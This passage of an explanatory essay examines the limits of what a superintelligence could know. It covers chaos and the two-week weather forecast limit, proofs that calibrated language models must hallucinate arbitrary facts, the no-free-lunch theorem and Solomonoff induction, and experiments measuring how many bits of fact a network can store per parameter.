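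This second result also assumes that any setup of one device is compatible with any setup of the other. If the question put to Bob could restrict the questions open to Alice, each might be able to infer the other. Marshall (2018), in *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge*, describes this condition as a kind of free will. She also reports that Wolpert jokingly uses the name "monotheism theorem" for one consequence, that a universe may contain at most one device that knows as much as any device could.

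Both results assume that the devices are part of the universe they are answering questions about, that each can give either answer, and that inferring something means being certain to get it right. The results don't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or any particular law of physics.

Wolpert points out that these limits often don't matter in practice, because people want answers to particular questions, and for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it. His proof doesn't prevent a machine from knowing a great deal about stars, cells and the weather. The machine can even learn its own answer afterwards by reading a log, because Wolpert treats the same machine at a later moment as a different device.

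### How small errors limit prediction

Most questions about the future have nothing to do with the machine's own answers. For many of these the obstacle is chaos, the exponential growth of small errors. If a measurement of a chaotic system starts with an error δ₀, the error after a time *t* is roughly δ₀*e*^(λ*t*). The number λ, known as the Lyapunov exponent, gives the rate of growth. A prediction stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, which happens after

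*t* ≈ (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error)

In tests where they started two runs of an AI weather model from almost the same state, Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, found that the difference between the runs doubled about once a day. That makes λ about 0.69 per day. For a forecaster who can tolerate an error of 5 °C, the formula gives these horizons:

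| Initial error | Useful prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 3.3 days |
| 0.05 °C | 6.6 days |
| 0.005 °C | 10.0 days |
| 0.0005 °C | 13.3 days |

Each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same 3.3 days. Forecasting one year ahead would need an initial error about 10¹¹⁰ times smaller than the error tolerated in the forecast. No instrument could make such a precise measurement, although storing it would be easy, since each extra day of prediction needs only one more bit per measured quantity.

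Pinball shows how quickly such errors can grow. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 240 million (5¹²) and is as large as the disks.

Measuring the ball more precisely would not help much. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less definite its velocity becomes. An 80-gram steel ball could still, in theory, have a position definite to about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom, without its velocity becoming too uncertain. In the AI Impacts post, Heninger concludes from the principle that nobody can prepare the ball with better than atomic precision, which overstates the limit for something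 as heavy as a pinball. But the extra precision would extend the prediction only from 12 bounces to about 22, and the vibrating atoms on the surfaces of the ball and the disks would probably spoil it sooner.

Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system's motion are often predictable even when the details are not, so a machine might know how often the ball hits each disk over thousands of games. In more complicated systems, the statistics can also change unpredictably, so the machine may not even know the odds.

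### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim trace this figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason for a limit, now known as the butterfly effect. Errors in small, fast motions such as gusts grow much more quickly than errors in large weather systems, and they spread to progressively larger scales.

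Suppose, as a simplification, that an error takes five days to spread from features 1,000 km wide to the whole weather map, 2.5 days to spread from features half that width to the 1,000 km ones, and so on, with the time halving at each smaller scale. The total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 days, so the forecast horizon never passes ten days, however small the features in which the error began. Under ordinary chaos, each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same amount of time, but here each gain adds less than the one before.

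Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from decades of weather records. After each run, they compared the forecast with the actual weather, then used backpropagation to reduce the error by slightly adjusting the starting conditions instead of the model's parameters. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. In a smaller set of longer runs, some skill remained until day 33.

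The method requires knowing what the weather did next, so these runs were not forecasts. The new starting conditions may also have made up for faults in GraphCast instead of describing the atmosphere better. When Vonich and Hakim used them in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at only 21 per cent, on day four. They still thought the natural explanation was that the atmosphere is predictable for at least 30 days at large scales, and that small-scale errors affect the large patterns less than Lorenz supposed.

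Another possible reason an AI weather model can have a long forecast horizon is that it has learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how tiny differences grow in AI models and in models that solve the equations of physics. In the physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models they grew slowly, and at the same rate however small they were. Hassanzadeh's team traced this behavior to training data that leave out small, fast motions. One version of the AI model Pangu-Weather moves forward 24 hours at a time, and another moves one hour at a time. The hourly version showed rapid error growth much more like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the daily version.

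Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting conditions alone and made small corrections to GraphCast's parameters. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they got by adjusting the starting conditions for the same 36 dates. A separate correction for each day of the run reduced it by 87 per cent. Any sufficiently flexible adjustment may simply fit an outcome that the researchers already know.

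They also found a sign that part of the improvement was real. When they accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it helped both models, the average improvement in Pangu-Weather rose from 14 to 21 per cent. This test could still miss errors that the two models share.

Forecasts made without hindsight still lose accuracy at around the traditional limit of two weeks. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, report that recent AI models do very well up to that point and deteriorate after it. Their own model, which ignores fine detail and predicts only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere, beat the leading European physics-based forecasts on several measures at five to six weeks. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI models for a simulated year. Some broke down, drifted away from realistic conditions or lost the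 seasons. The stable ones kept producing realistic weather, but the storms they simulated months ahead were not forecasts of storms on those dates.

The two-week figure is an estimate based on models, and later work may well raise it. Even with a longer limit, a superintelligence could not predict whether it will rain in La Paz on a given afternoon ten years from now, unless errors in the real atmosphere grow far more slowly than anyone has found.

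### Plans that don't need a forecast

Heninger and Johnson also argue that where chaos prevents anyone from making better predictions, extra intelligence is much less useful, so a superintelligence would have less of an advantage over people. They tentatively apply this to human behaviour. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and if the whole brain amplifies tiny uncertainties, people might be harder for a machine to manipulate. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain does this.

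Several readers objected on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI and reasoning. One commented on Heninger and Johnson's essay that people would ask a well-behaved machine for plans, not for predictions of unpredictable things, and that it would choose plans that don't rely on such predictions. People already plan this way. A farmer who can't know the date of next spring's last frost can still put up a greenhouse. Expert pinball players keep the ball away from the disks by holding it on the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it to them.

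Another commenter argued that a chaotic system is easy to steer, because a tiny push now can have a large effect later. Others replied that steering requires constant measurement and correction, and that the system drifts off again once the pushes stop. A commenter observed that people already manipulate one another without being able to predict exactly what anyone will do. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that arguments from chaos prove too much, since they would apply equally to humans.

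These replies are convincing about how powerful a machine could be. People reached the Moon without being able to forecast the weather a month ahead, and a machine that planned better than they did could achieve much more under the same uncertainty. Heninger and Johnson's argument holds mainly for tasks where success depends on an accurate forecast.

But the replies don't give the machine the missing knowledge. A greenhouse is useful because the farmer doesn't know when the frost will come. Control can make some future facts knowable. For example, a machine that runs a reliable thermostat can be fairly sure of a room's temperature next year. The machine is still uncertain about what it doesn't control. If it bought every ticket in a lottery, it would be sure to win, but it wouldn't know before the draw which ticket would win.

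## The mathematics of learning: what data cannot teach

A stranger's birthday can be as hard for a machine to work out as a lottery result, even though the date is decades old and the stranger knows it.

### A fact with no pattern behind it

Ignoring leap years, a stranger's birthday can fall on any of 365 dates. The dates are almost equally likely, so identifying the right one takes about 8.5 bits of information (log₂ 365). Birth rates vary slightly with the seasons, but a machine that allowed for this would still guess correctly for barely more than one stranger in 365. To do better, it needs information that depends on the actual date, such as a birth certificate, a birthday card or the stranger's own answer.

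In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, contrast arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, with systematic ones. Anyone who has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523, even if they have never seen that pair before, but no rule lets them work out a person's birthday from their name.

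Whether a fact is arbitrary depends on what else the learner has read. If one post mentions a party on the stranger's birthday and another dates the party to 9 May, a clever reader can infer the birthday. Intelligence helps a learner use such clues, and a superintelligence would probably find many that people miss, but with no clues it could only guess.

### Estimating what a learner has not seen

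A learner can estimate how much its data leave out. Alan Turing found the method while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and his assistant I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is

share of unseen cases ≈ number of items seen exactly once / sample size

Suppose a collection of text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times. Some people's birthdays appear repeatedly, but 200 appear only once. The estimate is that about 20 per cent (200/1,000) of further mentions from the same source would give a birthday that the collection lacks.

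This works because a mention picked at random from the 1,000 can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its birthday is missing from the other 999 exactly when that birthday appeared only once, which has a probability of 200 in 1,000. The error of the estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√*n* for a sample of size *n*, so with 1,000 mentions it is typically a few percentage points.

More text reduces the unseen share, but often slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the fraction of different items that appear just once stays constant as the collection grows. If the number of different people grew as the square root of the number of mentions, a hundred times as much text would lower the unseen share only from 20 per cent to 2 per cent.

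The estimate also covers only facts that would eventually appear in the source. A collection could contain 98 per cent of the birthdays in the next batch of newspapers and still lack most living people's birthdays, because newspapers never print them.

### From missing facts to false statements

Developers first train a language model only to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to be a useful assistant. Kalai and Vempala proved that a good base model must make some false statements, even if its training text contained no errors.

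Their argument rests on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if groups of statements appear in its output about as often as they do in the source of its training text. Training pushes a base model towards calibration because a model that gives a group too much probability can lower its average error by reducing that probability.

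Suppose a fifth of the birthday mentions in the source concern people missing from the training text. About a fifth of a calibrated base model's birthday statements will then be about such people. The model has no basis for choosing the right date over the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

The 2023 proof makes four main assumptions:

- The training documents are independent draws from one unchanging source, and each states at most one arbitrary fact.
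- Everything in the training text is true.
- There are far more plausible false statements than true ones.
- After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

Under these assumptions, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√*n*

Kalai and Vempala's main example is a post reporting who ate what for lunch, where and why. Suppose that in a set of a million such posts, half state a fact that appears only once, and that there are a million plausible falsehoods for every truth. The last two terms then come to 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model would make things up in at least 49 per cent of its lunch reports.

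At this level of confidence, the formula gives nothing for birthdays, because 300/364 is already 0.82. The 2025 theorem fixes this, and also allows for questions and for answers of "I don't know". It assumes that each question has a single right answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others, and that users ask the same mix of questions as appears in the training text. For birthdays it becomes

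error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that give a birthday seen only once, and δ measures miscalibration. If *s* is 20 per cent and the model is calibrated, a billion examples give a minimum error rate of about 19 per cent. A million examples give only about 8 per cent, because the correction for chance is larger. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is hardly above *s*, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

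Their proof compares generating statements with the easier task of judging them. The judge is tested on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. A language model can act as the judge by accepting any statement it gives a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible falsehoods. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, so the model generates any falsehood it accepts at least twice as often as that falsehood appears in the test. If the model wrongly rejects true statements, calibration means that the total probability it gives to low-probability statements is still about right, but nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The rate of false output is therefore at least about twice the rate of misjudgement.

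Real text breaks these assumptions because it contains errors and repeats facts in different words. Kalai's team expects such complications to raise the error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in experiments that the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the model and the data, so the formula predicts the direction of an effect better than its size.

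The theorem doesn't account for every mistake chatbots make. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training text. Most books and articles also appear several times, in catalogues and reference lists, yet chatbots have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for those errors, and a better model could avoid them.

### Saying "I don't know"

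Both formulas subtract miscalibration, so a model can avoid falsehoods by giving up calibration. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, gives the extreme case of a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. Such a model makes no errors but is useless. Kalai and colleagues suggest a more practical model that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise says "I don't know". They therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable and limit their result to base models.

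Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training data. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are rare and that the data don't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones. Under these assumptions, a model that produces new statements will, with high probability, produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text alone cannot eliminate these errors. To avoid them, the model has to abstain or find another source of information.

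Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, where the model says it doesn't know. A model that guesses a birthday at random therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, slightly more than it would by abstaining. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.99 points on average. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. Developers train released models well beyond the base model, so how often those models invent answers has to be measured.

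Abstaining when it doesn't know an answer makes a model more honest but doesn't give it the missing knowledge. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) treats abstention as a trade-off between avoiding false answers and guaranteeing answers to a wide range of questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions have no available answer, whatever the model's size, reasoning ability or access to search. The 2026 paper gives unlisted birthdays as an example of such questions.

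### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a much broader result, that all learners do equally well on average at predicting unseen cases if every possible combination of answers is equally likely. Suppose a learner knows whether water boils below 95 °C in eight of ten towns and has to predict the answer for the other two. If the four possible combinations of answers are equally likely, any pair of predictions will get one town right on average, so a learner that relies on altitude does no better than one that predicts the opposite.

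Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem extends this to every learning method. Every method has the same error rate on cases it has not seen, averaged equally over all possible worlds. This applies even to methods for choosing a method. Researchers often test several programs on data they have held back and pick the one that does best, but under Wolpert's average, picking the one that does worst would work equally well.

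The obvious objection is that the real world does not look like a uniform draw from all possible worlds. For 1,000 towns ranked by altitude, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible patterns of yes and no answers to whether water boils below 95 °C. Only 1,001 of those patterns have a cut-off altitude, with yes for every town above it and no for every town below. A uniform draw would almost never produce a world with such a law, but the real world has many, and people and machines have learned them.

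The objection defeats the argument that the theorem makes learning impossible or rules out superintelligence. Without claiming that all worlds are equally likely, Wolpert showed that data alone never justify preferring one method, so a learner must also assume something about how unseen cases resemble seen ones. David Hume similarly argued in the eighteenth century that experience can't prove that the future will resemble the past without already assuming it. A superintelligence would need such an assumption too, although it could start with those that have served science well.

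A stranger's birthday is close to a uniform random draw from the days of the year, so a learner who knows a million people's birthdays still knows almost nothing about the next person's.

### Solomonoff's ideal learner

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed assuming that a source of data is more probable the shorter the program that describes it. This assumption suits an enormous range of worlds. His method, Solomonoff induction, uses it to predict the bits of a string one at a time.

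1. List every program that calculates a probability for the next bit from the bits so far.
2. Give a program of length *L* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ. A 10-bit program gets eight times the weight of a 13-bit one.
3. When a new bit arrives, multiply each program's weight by the probability it gave to that bit. Programs that predicted badly lose weight.
4. Average the programs' predictions for the next bit, in proportion to their weights.

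Suppose a program of *K* bits describes the true source. The learner gives that program a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so its weighted average over all programs gives any run of data at least 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability. However long the data continue, the learner's total error in bits is therefore at most *K* more than that of someone who knew the source from the start.

Solomonoff also proved a bound on the error in the learner's probabilities. If we square the gap between the learner's probability and the true one at every step, the expected total is at most (*K* ln 2)/2, or about 3,466 for a source with a 10,000-bit description. Each gap of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the learner can expect fewer than 350,000 such gaps in an endless series of predictions. If the source follows a short physical law, the bound is small, which is one reason to think a very capable learner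 might infer such a law from few observations.

The bound guarantees much less for birthdays. A list of a billion strangers' birthdays almost certainly has no description much shorter than 8.5 billion bits, or about one gigabyte. The ideal learner would soon find that the dates are spread almost evenly over the year. It would find no further pattern, so it would still need about 8.5 bits of information to learn each new person's birthday.

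No machine can carry out Solomonoff's method. Some programs on the list run forever without making a prediction, and sorting them from the rest would require solving the halting problem. A computer can approach the right weights by running more programs for longer, but in general it can't compute how close it is.

The method of Turing's proof also shows that any predictor a computer can run will fail on some sequence. A program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate that sequence by outputting the opposite of every bit the predictor predicts. Solomonoff's learner would eventually recognise the pattern, but for any real superintelligence there would be a sequence of this kind that it could not learn.

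The ideal assumes that some program describes the source, which nobody has proved for the real world. Its weights also depend on the choice of programming language, because a rule that takes 100 bits in one language might take 10,000 in another. This choice can determine the prediction when there is little data, but it stops mattering with enough data.

### Facts that no dataset contains

All these results concern a learner with some stream of data, but many facts never enter one. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on questions that a superintelligence could not answer, separates questions that need only a better idea from those whose evidence was never measured or no longer exists. It adds a harder case, in which evidence survives but many different histories would have produced it. Undeciphered scripts can present a similar problem when too little text survives to choose between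 readings.

Suppose the stranger is a woman born in an English village in 1400. Thomas Cromwell first ordered parishes to record baptisms in 1538, and few earlier villagers left any record of their birth. Everyone who knew her birthday is dead. Light that left the village that day is now more than 600 light years away, and nothing can catch up with it. A scientist might date her skeleton to within several decades, and better methods may reveal more. The exact day of her birth is probably beyond recovery, though it is hard to be certain because nobody can list every trace an event leaves.

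Private facts are different, because somebody still knows them. The living stranger can tell the machine her birthday or refuse. A hospital may have it on file and be legally bound to keep it confidential. Some institutions prevent a record from existing. In a secret ballot nothing links a voter to a vote, so the machine would have to ask her how she voted and judge whether her answer was true. It could often make a good guess from her other opinions, which is why privacy laws restrict inference as well as access.

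In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek described a third reason why some knowledge is hard to collect. An economy depends heavily on what people on the spot know about particular circumstances. A shipper knows which vessel is sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows which house is about to come up for sale. No one has all of this knowledge, and much of it would be out of date before a statistician could compile it. Hayek argued that prices let people act on it without gathering it in one place. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and its users economise, although most of them never learn what caused the shortage.

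Hayek was arguing against central planning by human officials who used paper forms. A network of sensors and phones could now report the position and load of every ship by the minute, so part of what he thought impossible to collect has become routine. Other knowledge is still hard to collect. Skilled workers often can't explain how they judge a machine by its sound, and people may not know what they would pay for something until they have to choose. In such cases, a planner has nothing to record until people act.

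### How far new observation could go

A superintelligence could gather new data itself, and choosing its questions well would reduce how many it needed. Suppose a player has to find a stranger's birthday by asking yes-or-no questions. Going through the dates one by one takes 183 questions on average. Asking whether the birthday falls in the first half of the year, and then continuing to halve the remaining dates, takes at most nine. Even a superintelligence could not guarantee success with eight, because eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 256 dates.

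The same applies to experiments, though they are more complicated. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the economists' idea of marginal returns to ask how much extra intelligence helps when something else is in short supply. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his comparison with an air force, which gains little from hiring pilots when it has run out of planes.

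Amodei listed five factors that can limit the returns to intelligence. An online simulator, *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, applies them to fields such as drug discovery.

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so an experiment on them takes time however quickly the experimenter thinks.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
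- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so complicated or chaotic that even a very capable machine could predict them only a little further ahead than people can.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change all slow things down.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of ingenuity will send a signal faster than light.

In a passage that the blog Brothers Judd reproduces, he called it implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add little without more real-world data. He expected machines to find ways around many of the obstacles over time, but not around physical laws.

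A commenter on LessWrong, in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thought even this gave the obstacles too much weight. AI systems could become far more capable and have much more computing power, so the commenter asked how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get around most of Amodei's bottlenecks.

That is a fair reply where the missing information is still available. A machine could run thousands of experiments at once, design each to rule out as many theories as possible, or replace a slow animal study with cultured cells. It could build the larger accelerator sooner. Nobody knows how much time this would save, and Amodei's list doesn't settle the question. Gathering private and dispersed knowledge would depend more on what people allowed than on the machine's ability.

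New experiments are best for learning about things that happen repeatedly. A researcher who wants to know how water boils at altitude can boil another pot in La Paz. But she can learn the birthday of the woman born in 1400 only from evidence the birth left behind.

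## Training experiments: how many facts a network can hold

If a fact survives in writing, a language model can learn it from training text, but only if the model's parameters have room to store it. Real text is poor for measuring this capacity because nobody knows how many bits of fact an encyclopedia contains. Researchers instead train models on made-up facts, whose information content they can calculate.

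### Measuring capacity with invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people using a program that draws each name at random from 160 million possibilities, then draws the person's other details. One invented woman, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on 2 October 1996 and studied communications at MIT. Because every draw is random, the researchers know exactly how much information there is to learn about each person.

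| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Gender | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also include the city where each person works, but this adds no bits because the employer determines the city. The model must learn which of the 160 million possible names are in use. For *N* people, this takes about log₂(160 million / *N*) bits per person, or 10.6 bits if there are 100,000 people and 4 bits if there are 10 million.

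The program turns these details into English, with 50 different sentences to choose from for each one. A model with random parameters then trains on the biographies and nothing else. Afterwards the researchers measure its remaining error on the words that state facts, ignoring stock phrases such as "was born on". The calculation is

bits stored per parameter = (bits in the facts − bits of error remaining) / number of parameters

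If the model's error on Anya's birth date is 3 bits, for example, it has stored 13 of the 16.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the models' capacity reached about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. A model learned almost everything if its data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter.

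Deep and shallow networks both stored about 2 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training barely changed this, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7. Random facts can't be compressed, so an 8-bit parameter can hold at most 8 bits of them, and these networks reached about a quarter of that maximum.

### Repetition and low-quality text

With only 100 exposures to each fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. The number of exposures to a fact can differ greatly from the number of passes through the training text. One pass through a large collection of web pages might expose a network to the capital of the United States a million times and to a village's founding date once.

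Most web text contains few facts worth learning. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, so large that most of them never appeared. The models still saw each useful fact 100 times, but they stored only one-twentieth as much about these facts as they had without the extra text. More repetition recovered most of the loss. Compared with 100 exposures without the extra text, the models stored a third as much after 300 exposures and about 77% as much after 1,000.

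The harm depended on what the extra text contained. When it described the same 1,000 people over and over, the models learned the useful facts as well as before.

Labelling the source also helped, even though nothing in the training explained what the label meant. The researchers put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia paragraph. This reduced the loss of capacity at 100 exposures from twentyfold to twofold, and with 300 exposures the models stored as much as they had from 100 exposures of clean text.

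### Why other experiments give different figures

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and a whole string carried 704. They increased the number of strings until the total amount stored stopped rising. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

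Morris and colleagues train their models on random strings, which always appear in the same form, and count every bit of them. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models must also learn English phrasing and connect each name with details whose wording and order vary.

Repetition may explain part of the gap too. Morris and colleagues trained their models for a million steps, with 2,048 strings in each step. A model with 7 million parameters fills up at around 35,000 strings, and training on that many would have repeated each one nearly 60,000 times. The figure of 2 bits is a better guide to how many useful facts a model can hold, because the other figure measures memory for random strings.

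Small changes in the set-up can also lower the measured capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels, in which models stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to break the pattern. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the network's width. Basareh's team looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts without a mistake. They tuned the training settings carefully and showed the network each fact up to 40,000 times.

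The width the network needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. It was about 3 for 45 facts and 19 for 49,920 facts. At width 19, the body of the network has only 4,617 parameters, or about 152 bits of fact per parameter. No parameter can hold that many bits, so most of the information must be stored outside the body.

One table holds a list of 19 numbers for each of the 16,640 entities in the facts, and it makes up 99 per cent of the network's parameters. Counting all parameters, the network stored 2.18 bits per parameter, and the figure stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 for all the larger sets of facts.

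Basareh and colleagues also kept the number of facts at 9,216 while varying the number of entities. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table was tiny, but the width needed rose to 45. The total then comes to about 1.8 bits per parameter. Their experiments are small, but they support Allen-Zhu and Li's figure with a stricter test and much longer training.

### Founding years in a trillion parameters

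Suppose a model has to learn the founding years of many companies, and each company is equally likely to have been founded in any of 500 years. Each founding year takes log₂ 500, or about 9, bits to store. A trillion parameters at 2 bits each hold 2 trillion bits, enough for about 220 billion founding years.

That figure leaves out the bits needed to learn which names belong to real companies. If one in a million possible names does, this takes about 20 bits per company (log₂ 1,000,000). Each company then takes 29 bits in total, so the model has room for only 69 billion companies.

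Identifying a company adds fewer bits per fact when the model stores several facts about it. Ten 9-bit facts and one 20-bit name take 110 bits, or 11 bits per fact, which raises the total back to about 180 billion facts. A model could in principle save the 20 bits if people only ever asked it about real companies, but it would then be unable to distinguish real companies from invented ones and would give a founding year for both.

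### Does Wikipedia take 7 billion parameters or 1,000 billion?

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. But in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) estimate that to memorise all of Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters, not counting its table of tokens, and 100 passes through the data.

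Lu and colleagues trained models on real facts in a fixed form, such as "SpaceX, chief executive, Elon Musk". They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts for which it gave at least 95 per cent of the answers exactly. Capacity grew linearly with the number of parameters, and they used this trend to estimate how many parameters a model would need to hold all of Wikidata.

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Lu and colleagues |
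|---|---|---|
| Material | Wikipedia and textbooks, 20.5 billion words | Wikidata, about 15 billion facts |
| Exposures of each fact | 1,000 | 100 |
| Measure | Bits, with credit for partial knowledge | Exact answers only |
| Largest model trained | About 0.5 billion parameters | About 0.5 billion parameters |
| Estimated size needed | 7 billion parameters | 1,000 billion parameters |

Most of the difference comes from the amount of information. Picking one item out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, so suppose a typical Wikidata fact contains 30 bits. Fifteen billion facts then contain 450 billion bits, 32 times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li's 14 billion. With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, each parameter holds 1 bit instead of 2, so the model would need 450 billion parameters.

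That leaves a difference of about a factor of two. Lu's stricter definition may explain some of it, since a model gets no credit for a nearly right answer. Basareh and colleagues also criticise Lu's team for only partly tuning their models and for measuring how capacity grows with size after 50 to 200 passes. Lu's own results show capacity still rising until about 1,000 passes.

Both totals are estimates. Allen-Zhu and Li say only that they believe 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At that rate, an average Wikipedia article of about 700 words would contain fewer than 500 bits, or about 16 facts of 30 bits each, which looks low. If the average article contains 100 such facts, a network would need about 11 billion parameters to hold Wikipedia alone.

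Lu's count of 15 billion facts is probably too high, because it seems to include labels, references and technical records that the database keeps for each statement. The statements themselves number closer to 1.5 billion. By Lu's own linear fit, a network would need about 100 billion parameters to hold that many.

The two estimates no longer conflict once we correct for these differences. A model with a trillion parameters has ample room for the facts in Wikipedia and probably for those in Wikidata. It might even have room for Wikipedia's exact wording, because the 24 GB compressed copy contains about 192 billion bits, which would fill 96 billion parameters at 2 bits each.

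Models also waste some capacity on facts that follow from others. Lu and colleagues found that learning who runs a company and which company that person runs took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. Basareh's team, however, found savings for symmetric relations, such as "is a sibling of", where one fact implies another. The savings disappeared when the team tuned only two training settings, so better training may recover some of the wasted capacity.

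### Teaching a model to study

Repeating a text increases a model's exposure to the facts in it, but the model gains little from seeing the same words again. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, tried to make each repetition more useful. They prompted a model to list ways to study a document, such as putting its events on a timeline or writing a quiz. The model then used each method to write new text, and the researchers trained it on that text.

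They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Every method in this table except the baseline used the Wikipedia articles that contain the answers.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 7% |
| Repeating the articles | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |

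Active Reading scored 66 per cent, the same as giving the untrained model the right article along with each question. The generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts than the Active Reading text did, so coverage does not explain the difference. Lin and colleagues think variety explains it, because their method produced the least repetitive text.

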